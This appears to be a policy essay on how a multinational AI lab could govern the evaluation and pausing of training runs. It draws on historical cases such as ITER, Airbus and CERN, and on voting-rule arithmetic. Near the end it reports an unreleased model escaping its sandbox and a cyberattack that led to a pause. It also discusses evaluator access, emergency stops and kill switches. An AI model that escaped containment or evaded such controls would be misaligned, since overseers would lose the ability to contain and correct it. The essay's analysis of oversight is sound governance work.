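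Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an investigation, but the panel cannot block the model. If the members of a joint lab wanted something closer to ITER's arrangement, they could require in its statutes that a named outside body approve the test results before any large run starts or any weights leave the building.

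### The exemption for research

A research lab might also argue that the Act does not apply to it. The Act exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A separate clause exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

The first exemption would probably not cover EFAI for long. The Élysée says the lab should lead to a new generation of European technology start-ups, and a model that companies build products on no longer serves only research. The Act covers public bodies and free releases as well as commercial sales. Its definition of supplying a market requires "commercial activity", and a non-profit could still argue that posting weights online does not qualify. I doubt that argument would succeed when corporate sponsors are waiting to use the results, but no court has tested it.

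The second exemption matters more for a pause. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A lab could reply that the law itself excludes work done before a model reaches the market. If the lab is right, the Commission could intervene over a release, but not over the training run before it or a model used only inside the lab.

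The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. A joint lab that signed the code would still need a rule for who decides when seven governments disagree.

### Whether a treaty could put a lab out of reach

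Organisations created by treaty usually have legal immunities so that the host country cannot control them through its courts or police. Its officials may need permission to enter the buildings or read the files. If a lab had dangerous models, these immunities could keep out a regulator as well as a government trying to interfere.

CERN and ITER handle outside safety supervision differently. CERN, which has sites on both sides of the French–Swiss border, sets its own safety rules and signed a radiation protection agreement with both countries in 2010, so its outside supervision depends on cooperation. ITER must obey French safety law despite its immunities.

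An EDIC raises fewer difficulties because it is set up under EU law. The host country treats it as an international body for certain taxes, but that doesn't exempt it from the AI Act. The EU's Court of Justice can hear disputes between the consortium and its members, and the host country's law covers matters that the EU rules don't.

A lab founded by treaty with countries outside the EU would be harder to supervise. The AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world who put models on the European market, and it has no general exemption for international organisations. But the Act's duties are of limited use if inspectors cannot enter the lab and courts cannot enforce a fine. The Commission would have little power over a lab like Intelsat for AGI, with most of its votes and perhaps most of its computers in the United States, until the lab offered a model in Europe.

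The founders could solve much of this by copying ITER's clause on national safety law, but that clause gives a regulator only the powers that the host country's law already contains. ITER's hold points existed because French nuclear law let the regulator impose them. In a country with no system for approving AI training, a promise to obey local law would not let a regulator refuse a training run, so the treaty would have to create that power.

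### Would governments do better without a joint lab?

A joint lab may distract governments from setting binding limits on all developers. EFAI took more than a year to go from announcement to launch, and its members still have to agree on their contributions and legal arrangements. The same officials could have spent that time negotiating rules for every developer. A joint lab cannot pause a competitor's models, however carefully it treats its own. Governments that own a lab may also become less willing to accept limits that would slow it down.

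A government that wants to enforce limits needs people who understand frontier models, and a lab with serious computing power can recruit them more easily. The French regulator relied on similar technical experts at ITER. One agreement can also include both joint ownership and binding limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. The plan's failure suggests that combining joint ownership with binding limits makes agreement harder, though the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other.

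The worry about distraction applies fairly strongly to EFAI, whose stated aims are talent, scientific breakthroughs and technological independence. A lab founded to catch up with American and Chinese companies is a poor substitute for limits on those companies. The worry applies less to a treaty that also bars its members from training larger models elsewhere.

Another option is for many countries to buy shares in the leading AI companies. They would share in the profits without building a lab, negotiating work-shares or waiting for seven cabinets to agree. A country could start almost immediately and spread its money over several companies. If the main fear is that a few Americans will collect all the wealth from AI, buying shares is probably a cheaper remedy than a joint lab.

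Owning shares gives a government only limited power to stop a dangerous model. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a limited list of proposals, but they do not normally decide whether a training run continues. Companies can also give their founders shares with extra votes, which reduces other shareholders' influence. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is still a small shareholder in almost every company it holds. Seven countries with 3% each would have 21% if they always voted together, enough to get a chief executive's attention. A government that wanted more power would need a contractual right to halt training or block a release, like the special rights that France and Germany kept over some of Airbus's military work. Without that right, a shareholder alarmed by a test result could sell its shares to protect its money, but the sale would not stop the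 training run.

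## What the cases share and where they differ

Founders who want a working right to stop a model can learn from eight episodes in projects where several countries shared the cost or the work.

| Case | Funding rule | Who could stop work | If nobody decided | What happened | Link between rule and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europa rocket | Each government placed the contracts for its own part | Governments, by withholding money | Work went on a month at a time | No satellite reached orbit, and the programme ended in 1973 | Strong for the failed flights, weak for the ending |
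| Ariane 6 and Vega | Geographic return | States paying for the next phase | The current phase continued | Ariane 6 flew four years late, and Vega rockets failed in 2020 and 2022 | Moderate for the delay; inquiries found none for the failures |
| ExoMars, 2020 | Each agency supplied hardware | Either agency | The spacecraft stayed on the ground | The agencies postponed the launch to finish tests | Moderate for the default, weak for the funding |
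| ExoMars, 2022 | Each agency supplied hardware | ESA's Council or Russia | The spacecraft stayed on the ground | ESA suspended its work with Russia | Weak, because of the war |
| Airbus A380 | National shares, by custom | Airbus's managers | Production continued | Wires did not fit, and deliveries began two years late | Moderate |
| A400M | Work in line with orders | Airbus for the engine choice, each country for its own aircraft | Aircraft kept flying | A European engine won on its second chance, and an aircraft crashed in 2015 | Strong for the second chance; investigators published none for the crash |
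| ITER | Members supplied parts | The French nuclear regulator | The weld waited | The weld is still waiting | Strong for the clause on French law, weak for the parts |
| Eurofighter exports | Each partner made the same parts of every jet | Any partner government | No licence, so no sale | Germany held up a Saudi order for more than five years | Strong |

"Strong" means an inquiry, an official document or a decision-maker's own words establish the link. "Moderate" means the link is a reasonable inference, and "weak" means something else explains the outcome at least as well.

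### Quotas and early choices

Governments usually want to know what work they will get before they promise money, so a work-share quota might settle technical choices before the design is complete. Europa and ITER both fit this pattern. ITER's Council cannot move a component to a better supplier unless the member that holds the work agrees. Britain kept a share of the Eurofighter work that was based on more aircraft than it had ordered. The A380 had no formal quota, but its division of work was just as rigid, which suggests that factories and jobs can fix the shares without a treaty.

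ExoMars fits the pattern badly because ESA lost two major partners and redistributed their work, although at great cost. The A400M's engine and Ariane 6's shared booster motor are mixed cases. Airbus could still reject the first A400M engine after firms had divided the work on it, but it then gave a European consortium another chance under political pressure.

Quotas seem to make suppliers harder to change than designs. Airbus could rewire the A380, but it could not easily take the work away from Hamburg. A joint AI lab would probably find it easier to change how it trains a model than which country tests it.

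### Faults where the parts meet

The most consistent pattern in the cases is that faults appeared where one team's work met another's. This happened in Europa, the first Ariane 5, the ExoMars test lander, the A380 and the A400M. Nationality explains less of the pattern than one might expect. Europa's worst wiring ran between two German firms, and the A400M dispute over software installation at Seville could have arisen within one country.

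ITER and the Vega rocket lost in 2020 fit badly because ITER's misshapen vessel sectors and Vega's crossed cables were manufacturing faults. The Eurofighter's export disputes involved no technical fault.

Faults at the joins between parts are also likely in any large machine, whoever builds it. Each factory tests its own part before delivery and catches many of the faults inside it, so the faults that survive until a launch or first flight are disproportionately ones that no factory could have found alone. An inquiry into a rocket built by a single country would find them too. Dividing the work among countries probably adds more joins, and it may make sites reluctant to admit problems to their rivals, as a French union leader alleged about the A380.

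### Vetoes and the default outcome

A veto can be expected to preserve whatever happens when nobody decides. The Eurofighter is the clearest example, because Germany could block a sale by waiting. ESA's geographic return survives partly because any one member can block its abolition. Europa's Council remained indecisive for more than ten months while monthly payments kept the work going.

Several cases don't test the pattern. All of ESA's members agreed about ExoMars in 2022, so none of them needed a veto. Airbus's managers dealt with the A380's wiring problems, and each country made its own decision about flying the A400M after the crash. At ITER, the regulator's power mattered more than any member's vote.

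France's threat over ESRO's spending in 1970 and the German parliamentarians' threat over the A400M's funding in 2003 both contradict it. In each case, politicians used their control over one decision to influence another that they could not block directly. Founders of a joint lab should therefore ask, for each decision that needs unanimity, what a government could demand in exchange for its vote.

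### An authority outside the funders

ITER is the only case that clearly shows an outside authority stopping work the funders wanted to continue. The French regulator had legal power and expert advisers, and it also had a hold point, a stage the work could not pass without its approval.

The A400M case suggests that an outside authority may achieve little on its own. The European Aviation Safety Agency received a warning about erased engine data seven months before the crash, but the aircraft still took off without the data.

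In other cases, insiders or customers stopped work. The heads of ESA and Roscosmos postponed ExoMars in 2020, Airbus rejected an engine as a buyer, and Germany, one of Eurofighter's funders, blocked sales of the jet. Work can therefore be stopped without an outside regulator, and the evidence that a regulator can stop it comes from one well-documented case.

### Seven votes on one training run

None of the cases isolates the effect of a voting rule, but simple arithmetic can. Suppose a joint lab has seven members. Each correctly judges whether a training run is dangerous with probability 0.8, and they judge independently. If stopping the run takes at least m votes, the binomial formula gives the chance that they stop it:

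P(stop) = Σ C(7, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = 7

Here q is the chance that a given member votes to stop, which is 0.8 for a dangerous run and 0.2 for a safe one. C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. A majority stops a dangerous run if four, five, six or seven members vote to stop. The chances of those four outcomes are 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%, which add up to 96.7%.

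| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of wrongly stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 21% | 0.001% |
| Four (a majority) | 97% | 3% |
| Three | 99.5% | 15% |
| Two | 99.96% | 42% |
| Any one | over 99.99% | 79% |

How much a false alarm matters depends on how many runs are safe. Suppose a lab does 100 runs and five of them are dangerous. If all seven members must agree to stop a run, the lab will on average let four of the five dangerous runs continue. If any one member can stop a run, the lab will almost certainly catch all five, but it will also halt about 75 of the 95 safe ones. Members would probably abolish that rule within a year unless halted runs could restart quickly. If a majority can stop a run, the lab will wrongly halt about three safe runs and have about a one-in-six chance of missing at least one dangerous run.

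### When the members share their evidence

The formula assumes, as the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet did, that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each is right more than half the time. With enough such voters, a majority is almost never wrong. Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, calls that conclusion incorrect in almost all real applications.

The premise that members judge independently is the weaker one for a joint lab, because its seven delegations would probably all read the same test report. If they all follow the report, they vote as a block and the voting rule makes no difference. With a report that is right 80% of the time, every rule in the table stops 80% of dangerous runs and 20% of safe ones.

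Dietrich and List (2004) proved a more general version in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that.

The voting rule still matters a little if members sometimes misread the report. Suppose the report is right 80% of the time and each member reads it correctly 95% of the time. The members would stop a dangerous run 56% of the time if all must agree to stop it, 80% if a majority must agree and 86% if any one member can stop it. That range is much narrower than 21% to over 99.99%. Adding an eighth government would barely help, but adding a second independent test would help much more. If each test is right 80% of the time and the lab stops whenever either one raises an alarm, it would stop 96% of dangerous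 runs, but also 36% of safe ones.

The arithmetic also holds only if every member wants the right answer. Europa's Council had a single thorough review and still could not decide, because its members disagreed about money. Better testing would not have settled that dispute, or the one between Britain and Germany over the Eurofighter, which was not about how well the aircraft flew.

### Why a unanimous vote can err more often

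Members may also vote strategically. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that strategic voting can make a jury that must be unanimous convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

The same argument applies to a lab that needs seven approvals to release a model. One member's test suggests the model is unsafe. That member's vote changes the outcome only if six others have approved, since otherwise the model won't be released anyway. But if six others have approved, the test result is probably a mistake, so the member approves too. Every other doubtful member can reason the same way, so approvals carry less information than they appear to.

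Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, that tests are right 80% of the time, and that members mind both kinds of mistake equally. Let s be the chance that a member with a bad result approves anyway. A safe model gets a given member's approval with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2s, and a dangerous one with probability b = 0.2 + 0.8s. A bad result is four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A doubtful member is therefore undecided when six approvals point the other way just as strongly:

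(a ÷ b)⁶ = 4, which gives s ≈ 0.68

The seven members then release a dangerous model with probability b⁷, or about 12%, and block a safe one with probability 1 − a⁷, or about 37%. Under majority rule, they would make each mistake about 3% of the time. If every member voted according to its own test, they would release a dangerous model under unanimity only 0.001% of the time, so nearly all of the extra danger comes from members trusting one another's approval.

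The result depends on how sure members want to be that a model is safe before they approve it. If each wanted to be 90% sure, the chance of releasing a dangerous model would fall to about 0.6%, lower than under majority rule. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends unanimity by allowing for mistrials and for discussion among jurors. If members can compare results before they vote, they don't have to guess what the others have seen. Governments do talk before votes, so the 12% is more useful as a warning about secret or hurried ballots than as a forecast. A lab could easily reduce the risk by circulating every team's result before anyone votes.

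### The joint-decision trap

A real council meets repeatedly under policies it adopted years earlier. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that this changes the effect of unanimity.

When governments first negotiate, each can go its own way if they fail to agree, so a deal has to benefit all of them. Once they have a common policy and cannot easily leave, that policy stays in force if they fail to agree on a new one. It fits less and less well as circumstances change, but a single member that still likes it can keep it in place.

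Scharpf's main European example was the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels. Surpluses grew, and the policy's cost rose from about 6 billion ECU (the European currency unit of the time) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Even modest changes to it that year required the combined threats of a British exit and bankruptcy.

The members also tend to keep the rule that causes the problem. Scharpf defined the trap as an arrangement that tends to produce worse policies than a single government with similar resources could, but still suits every participant with the power to change it. He had found much the same in West Germany, where the federal government and the states planned universities and regional aid together. They divided money by simple formulas based on figures such as population or the number of registered cars. If equal treatment was impossible,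 the losers at least kept the amount they had received before. ESA's guaranteed minimum return is a similar promise.

Scharpf thought the trap required both unanimity and members who bargained over their separate interests instead of treating the decision as a common problem. He thought a shared sense of vulnerability made cooperation easier, and a frightening test result might create that sense among the members of an AI lab. But the result might also make cooperation harder if some members thought the model would give them an advantage over the rest.

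He excluded one-off decisions and associations that members can easily leave. ExoMars in 2022 is therefore a poor example, and the argument applies only in a limited way to ESA's optional programmes. Europa fits only in part, because France and Germany could withdraw, and did. The trap is therefore a better guide to a joint lab's standing rules than to an emergency pause. If the members agreed unanimously in 2027 on which abilities count as dangerous, one government satisfied with that list could block changes to it in 2029, when the models would be very different.

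Critics have pointed out that the European Community escaped more often than the theory suggests. It cut its guaranteed cereal prices by roughly a third in 1992, and later treaties extended majority voting. Falkner's *The EU's Decision Traps* (2011) catalogues ways out, including moving a dispute to a different forum or choosing a different legal basis for a law. According to a *Book Review* of the volume, the strongest is the power of the Commission and the European Court of Justice to impose decisions on member states. A joint lab would not have this way out unless its founders gave an outside body similar authority. Falkner's volume also concludes that most ways out are beyond politicians' immediate reach, so they are often unavailable when a problem becomes pressing.

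Scharpf's standard of comparison is open to criticism too, because he measured joint bodies against a unitary government of similar size, which the members of the Community were never going to create. National governments also keep farm subsidies long after the original reasons for them have gone.

### Uneventful projects and CERN

The bias towards studying failed projects can make a harmless rule look like a cause of failure. Suppose 40 out of 50 joint projects use quotas, and one project in five fails with or without them. Historians would find quotas in eight of the ten failures. They could see that the rule made no difference only if they also studied the 32 quota projects that succeeded.

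CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a useful check because it has succeeded with different rules. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a simple majority of the states voting decides anything for which the treaty sets no other rule. Approving a new programme, choosing the Director-General and setting the scale of contributions each require the votes of two-thirds of all members. CERN's rules of procedure (2023) list only two decisions that require unanimity: admitting a member and amending the Convention.

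Some smaller vetoes remain. Any state taking part in a programme can block a change to the ceiling on one member's share of the programme's cost. The Council can require consensus on a major decision to secure strong political support. In an extreme emergency, its president can waive the usual ten days' notice of a special meeting, but a single state can still insist on receiving the papers for a decision a week in advance. An AI lab that copied these rules would need an exception for pauses.

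Contributions follow national income, so richer countries pay more without getting more votes. CERN also has a form of work-share. *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* calls a country "poorly balanced" if its return coefficient for supply contracts falls below 1. But CERN applies this rule mainly when it buys something, rather than assigning each country a section of the machine beforehand. According to Horridge (2018), in *ILO Training 2018*, mid-sized orders go to the lowest offer that meets the requirements, but those of 100,000 Swiss francs or more are also subject to rules that help underrepresented countries.

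Bastianin and Del Bo studied firms that had registered as possible suppliers for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A firm's technology strongly affected whether it received an order, but the rules on national return and a home bias also mattered. This is some evidence that a lab can have a mild return rule and still choose suppliers on merit. The study measured orders, so it doesn't show whether the rule made any component better or worse.

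CERN is also easier to run than a frontier AI lab would be. Its Convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so its members don't need to vote on which of them may have access to a dangerous result.

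## Evaluating a model and pausing its training

A joint AI lab will sometimes have to decide whether to continue a training run when its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, "may meet" the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. A single company could decide how to respond by itself, but in a lab owned by seven states, the governments might have to agree on a response.

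### An unclear result in a seven-state lab

Suppose each of the seven states lends the lab a supercomputer. The lab has reached reinforcement learning, a late part of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the lab adjusts it to do more of what works. Six machines run copies of the model and send the copies' attempts to the seventh, which makes the adjustments and returns an updated model every few hours. This training is easier to spread across borders than earlier stages because the machines exchange data less often. It also puts a recent copy of the weights in seven countries.

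Under the lab's safety rules, the model counts as dangerous if it can break into at least 40% of a set of imitation company networks without help. A national institute in one of the states runs 50 trials, and the test software crashes in six of them. The model succeeds in 17 of the 44 completed trials, or 39%, and fails in the other 27. Depending on how the crashed trials would have gone, the success rate across all 50 could be anywhere from 34% to 46%. Even if the crashed trials are ignored, a sample of 44 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

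The institute's staff know the result within the hour. If they are civil servants, their own ministry may hear about it before the lab's director does, and the other six governments may hear last. The director also has a reason to keep quiet for a few days, since repeating the crashed trials might show that the result was a false alarm. A rule that sent every such result to the director and all seven delegations at the same time would take almost no effort.

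### If stopping the run needs a vote

Suppose the lab's board can stop a run by a vote of at least four of its seven members. The director hears about the result on day 2 and asks the institute to repeat the six crashed trials. The institute finishes on day 6 with two more successes, bringing the total to 19 out of 50, or 38%. But training has continued, and the institute used the latest copy of the model for the repeats, so the total combines results from two versions. A worried delegate can argue that the newer version may be better at hacking, while one who wants to carry on can point out that the score is below the limit.

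Any member can ask for a bigger test. Cutting the margin of error to 5 points would take roughly 360 trials on computers that the training team is using. Unless the lab's rules give testers priority, someone has to negotiate for computer time. Meanwhile, the delegates ask their governments for instructions. When the board meets on day 20, three members vote to stop, two vote to continue and two abstain, so training continues. The results of the bigger test arrive on day 27, when the version of the model it tested is already two weeks old.

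It might be unclear whether the director could have stopped the run alone. CFG's blueprint for a European lab gives the lab's leaders full autonomy over day-to-day decisions and limits political influence to high-stakes strategic ones. A two-week halt to repeat a test could count as either. If the charter named who can order a short halt, the lab would avoid arguing about it when a halt is needed.

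In a lab with this voting rule, training will probably (about 75%) continue for at least two weeks after the first unclear result. This estimate is a judgement based on a few cases. ESA's members took three weeks to suspend ExoMars even though they all agreed. The prediction would be refuted if the board voted to stop within two weeks, before the director or a computer operator had done so.

### If each stage needs approval

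Now suppose the lab divides the same run into 30-day stages, and the machines stop at the end of each stage unless four members approve the next. The unclear result arrives on day 10 of a stage. Very little is different for the next 20 days, because training continues and the institute repeats its trials. If the members split as before when the stage ends, with two in favour of continuing, three against and two abstaining, the machines stop.

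The members who want to continue training now have a reason to pay for the bigger test, since a clear result is their best hope of winning over the others. They had a reason to delay the test when stopping required a vote. The test is also easier to run during the pause, because the model isn't changing and the computers are idle.

Even with stage approval, a model that gets a bad result on the first day of a stage can train for another 29 days before the lab needs permission to continue. Shorter stages would reduce this delay but require more votes, and delegates who have approved eight stages without trouble may barely read the ninth report. Giving the director the power to halt a run for two weeks would help more than shortening the stages.

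Developers have begun to consider a similar requirement for training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, as a goal to work towards, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft. If the company also judges its own documentation, the check is weaker than the French regulator's hold point at ITER.

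After an unclear result, a board with this rule would probably delay the next stage for at least a week, then approve it within a month without a decisive test. Idle machines are expensive and visible, and an ambiguous risk is easy to play down. Confidence in this prediction is only about 60%. It would be wrong if the board approved the stage on time, or if it withheld approval for more than a month or until it got a clear result.

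### Sharing out the tests

If a work-share quota covered testing, each of the seven national institutes would expect about a seventh of the work. The simplest way to divide it would be by subject, with one institute testing for hacking, another for biology, a third for persuasion and so on.

Some dangerous abilities combine skills from different fields. A model might talk an employee into revealing a password and then use it to enter a company's network. The persuasion institute would test the conversation, and the hacking institute would test networks with no employees to talk to, so neither would test the whole attack. Europa's wiring and the A380's cables failed in a similar way, where the work of different teams had to fit together.

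A quota may also assign less qualified people to a test. If the two best hacking teams are in the same country, one may have to work on something else. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

CFG's blueprint would avoid some of this. It spreads ordinary research among partner institutions in several countries, but generally keeps work with military or criminal uses in secure, central teams. Most tests for dangerous abilities would count as the second kind of work. CFG also warns that countries with significant influence over funding might favour projects that benefit their own industries. A government that wanted testing contracts would then have a reason to argue that a test was not very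 sensitive.

A lab could also design a quota that improved its testing. With seven subjects and seven institutes, each institute could test two subjects, so that each subject was tested in two countries. The shares would still be equal. The lab would pay for twice as much testing, but it would get a second opinion on every subject, provided that the two institutes didn't use the same software.

If the lab instead assigns one institute to each subject, at least one of its first three large models will probably finish training with a serious gap between the institutes' tests (65% confidence). A thorough outside review that found no such gap in any of the three would refute this.

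The states might also certify the parts they contribute. One could supply training data and certify that it had removed instructions for making pathogens, while another certified the software that monitors the model. If seven certificates were each independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all seven were right would be about 70% (0.95⁷), and none of them would cover how the parts worked together.

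A supplier usually knows its own part best, so it should test first. But an institute that reports a fault in its own work may lose the contract, as the A380 case suggested. Institutes will probably report fewer serious faults in their own contributions than outside teams find in the same material (80% confidence). This prediction would be wrong if several independent re-tests found the same number of serious faults as the institutes reported. The lab could reduce the problem by requiring a second institute to sign each certificate.

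### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. National institutes in a joint lab would struggle to meet that standard, because the governments that fund them would also own the lab. An evaluator from outside the seven states' institutes could give every delegation the same findings at the same time.

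Two companies now have outside evaluators on their premises. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners, including METR and the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two groups' terms.

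| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, with selected tests and records | Selected models, training data and copies saved during training |
| Team | Six people | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

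Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto. Critics have been less happy with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

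A narrow assessment can still be useful if it covers the right thing. METR's work at OpenAI will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Timing also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught several recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. In the seven-state lab, an evaluator who arrived after training could not help on day 20.

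Companies had already given evaluators some of this access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

More access doesn't always produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure too. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

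A joint lab could make redaction much worse by giving every government the right to ask for it. If each of the seven governments independently removed a tenth of the evidence, only about 48% would remain. The public might have to accept some redactions, but the lab's board should see the full report. The lab could follow Transluce's agreement, under which a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's report without redactions. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, but the published terms do not give Transluce the power to halt a training run.

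In a joint lab, each supercomputer's operator might also have to approve an evaluator's access, so there is about a 65% chance that outside evaluators will see less of the lab's first large model than METR can see at Anthropic. This prediction would be wrong if an agreement gave evaluators employee-like access at every site during training.

### When a member would vote to pause

Even if all seven members read the same report and agree about the danger, they may vote differently, because a pause costs some of them more than others. In a simple model, a member votes to pause if:

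probability of harm × loss > delay cost + lost contracts

The threshold is therefore:

probability of harm at which it votes to pause = (delay cost + lost contracts) ÷ loss

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would cost a member €10 billion and a delay would cost it €50 million. The member votes to pause if it thinks the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If a pause would also cost its firms €150 million in contracts, the threshold rises to 2%.

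Suppose every member put the probability of harm at 0.4% before the hacking test, so none wanted to pause. An unclear result three times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one would raise that probability to about 1.2%. Members without contracts at stake would then vote to pause, while those with €150 million at stake would vote to continue. If four of the seven members were in the second group, there would be no majority for a pause.

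The €150 million figure is probably too high for a short pause, which postpones most contracts without ending them. If the pause had a 20% chance of becoming a cancellation, the expected loss would be €30 million and the threshold would be 0.8%. The lab could reduce both further by promising to keep paying contractors while the machines were idle.

A quota could even make some members keener to pause. If the extra tests would bring a country's institute €20 million of work, the country's net cost would fall to €30 million and its threshold to 0.3%. Its greater willingness to pause might be useful, but the other members would have good reason to question its motives.

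The threshold also depends on whose losses a government counts. If the €10 billion were the total loss to all seven states, divided equally, and each government counted only its own share, that share would be about €1.4 billion. The threshold would then be 3.5% without lost contracts and 14% with them. Governments might not count harm to people outside the seven countries at all.

For a lab the size of EFAI, idle computers would be a fairly small part of the cost of a pause. At €2 per GPU-hour, a six-week pause would waste about €23 million of planned computing time, or a little over €3 million per state. Contracts or the fear of falling behind could easily matter more.

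The member governments with the most work at stake will probably oppose pauses more often than the others (70% confidence). Governments don't vote on financial interest alone, and a minister may worry mainly about being blamed for a delay or a disaster. The prediction would be wrong if, over several divided votes, these members opposed pauses no more often than the others.

### Anthropic's delay

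Anthropic put off a training run in late 2026 without needing any government's vote. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary.

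Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement on a discussion site, where one reader asked whether the company might be using the time and computers for later training of other models, as it would have done anyway.

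The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days, which it thought was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The company is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones. If it kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, according to the group's model.

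These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't measure what Anthropic said it was trying to achieve. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the estimates show why a joint lab's charter should specify what a pause covers. Stopping the training run is enough if the board only wants time to finish a test, but if it wants to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, it may also have to restrict the research that would make the next run more powerful.

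Anthropic's decision was easier than the seven-state lab's because Anthropic had not begun the run and was not arguing over a test. OpenAI's pause in August is a closer match. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that other training continued.

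A company can pause training quickly because few people have to agree, but it can end the pause just as quickly when a competitor releases something impressive. Under the wrong rules, a board that needed four votes to resume training would be slower than a company to stop it, but it would also be harder to rush into resuming.

### Why pausing might be easier than it looks

An operator can halt a training run within minutes and restart it later from a saved copy, which isn't possible with a half-welded reactor. Because a short halt is easy to reverse, there is a good case for letting one person order one without a vote. Voting rules still matter, though, because the delay in the seven-state lab came from the governments, and a faster switch would not have helped them agree. An emergency stop also has to work, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports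 that OpenAI's failed during an incident in September 2026.

A worried member could also withdraw its computing time. If it owned the machine that adjusts the model, training would stop. If it owned one of the other six machines, the lab would lose only a sixth of the practice attempts, and 60 more days of training would take 72 days at worst. The lab might also rent replacements. At the same assumed price, a seventh of EFAI's planned computing time would cost about €29 million a year. A withdrawal would also be slow to reverse if the other members were angry, and the withdrawing government could lose its influence over the model and its share of the work.

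The "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a stronger version of this power. The project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member have access to. Their main purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a smaller founder that lost a vote on a pause might be able to use one. The plan does not specify whether one founder could act alone or who could turn the machines back on. Without a rule for restarting them, a kill switch might be too drastic to use over an unclear test result.

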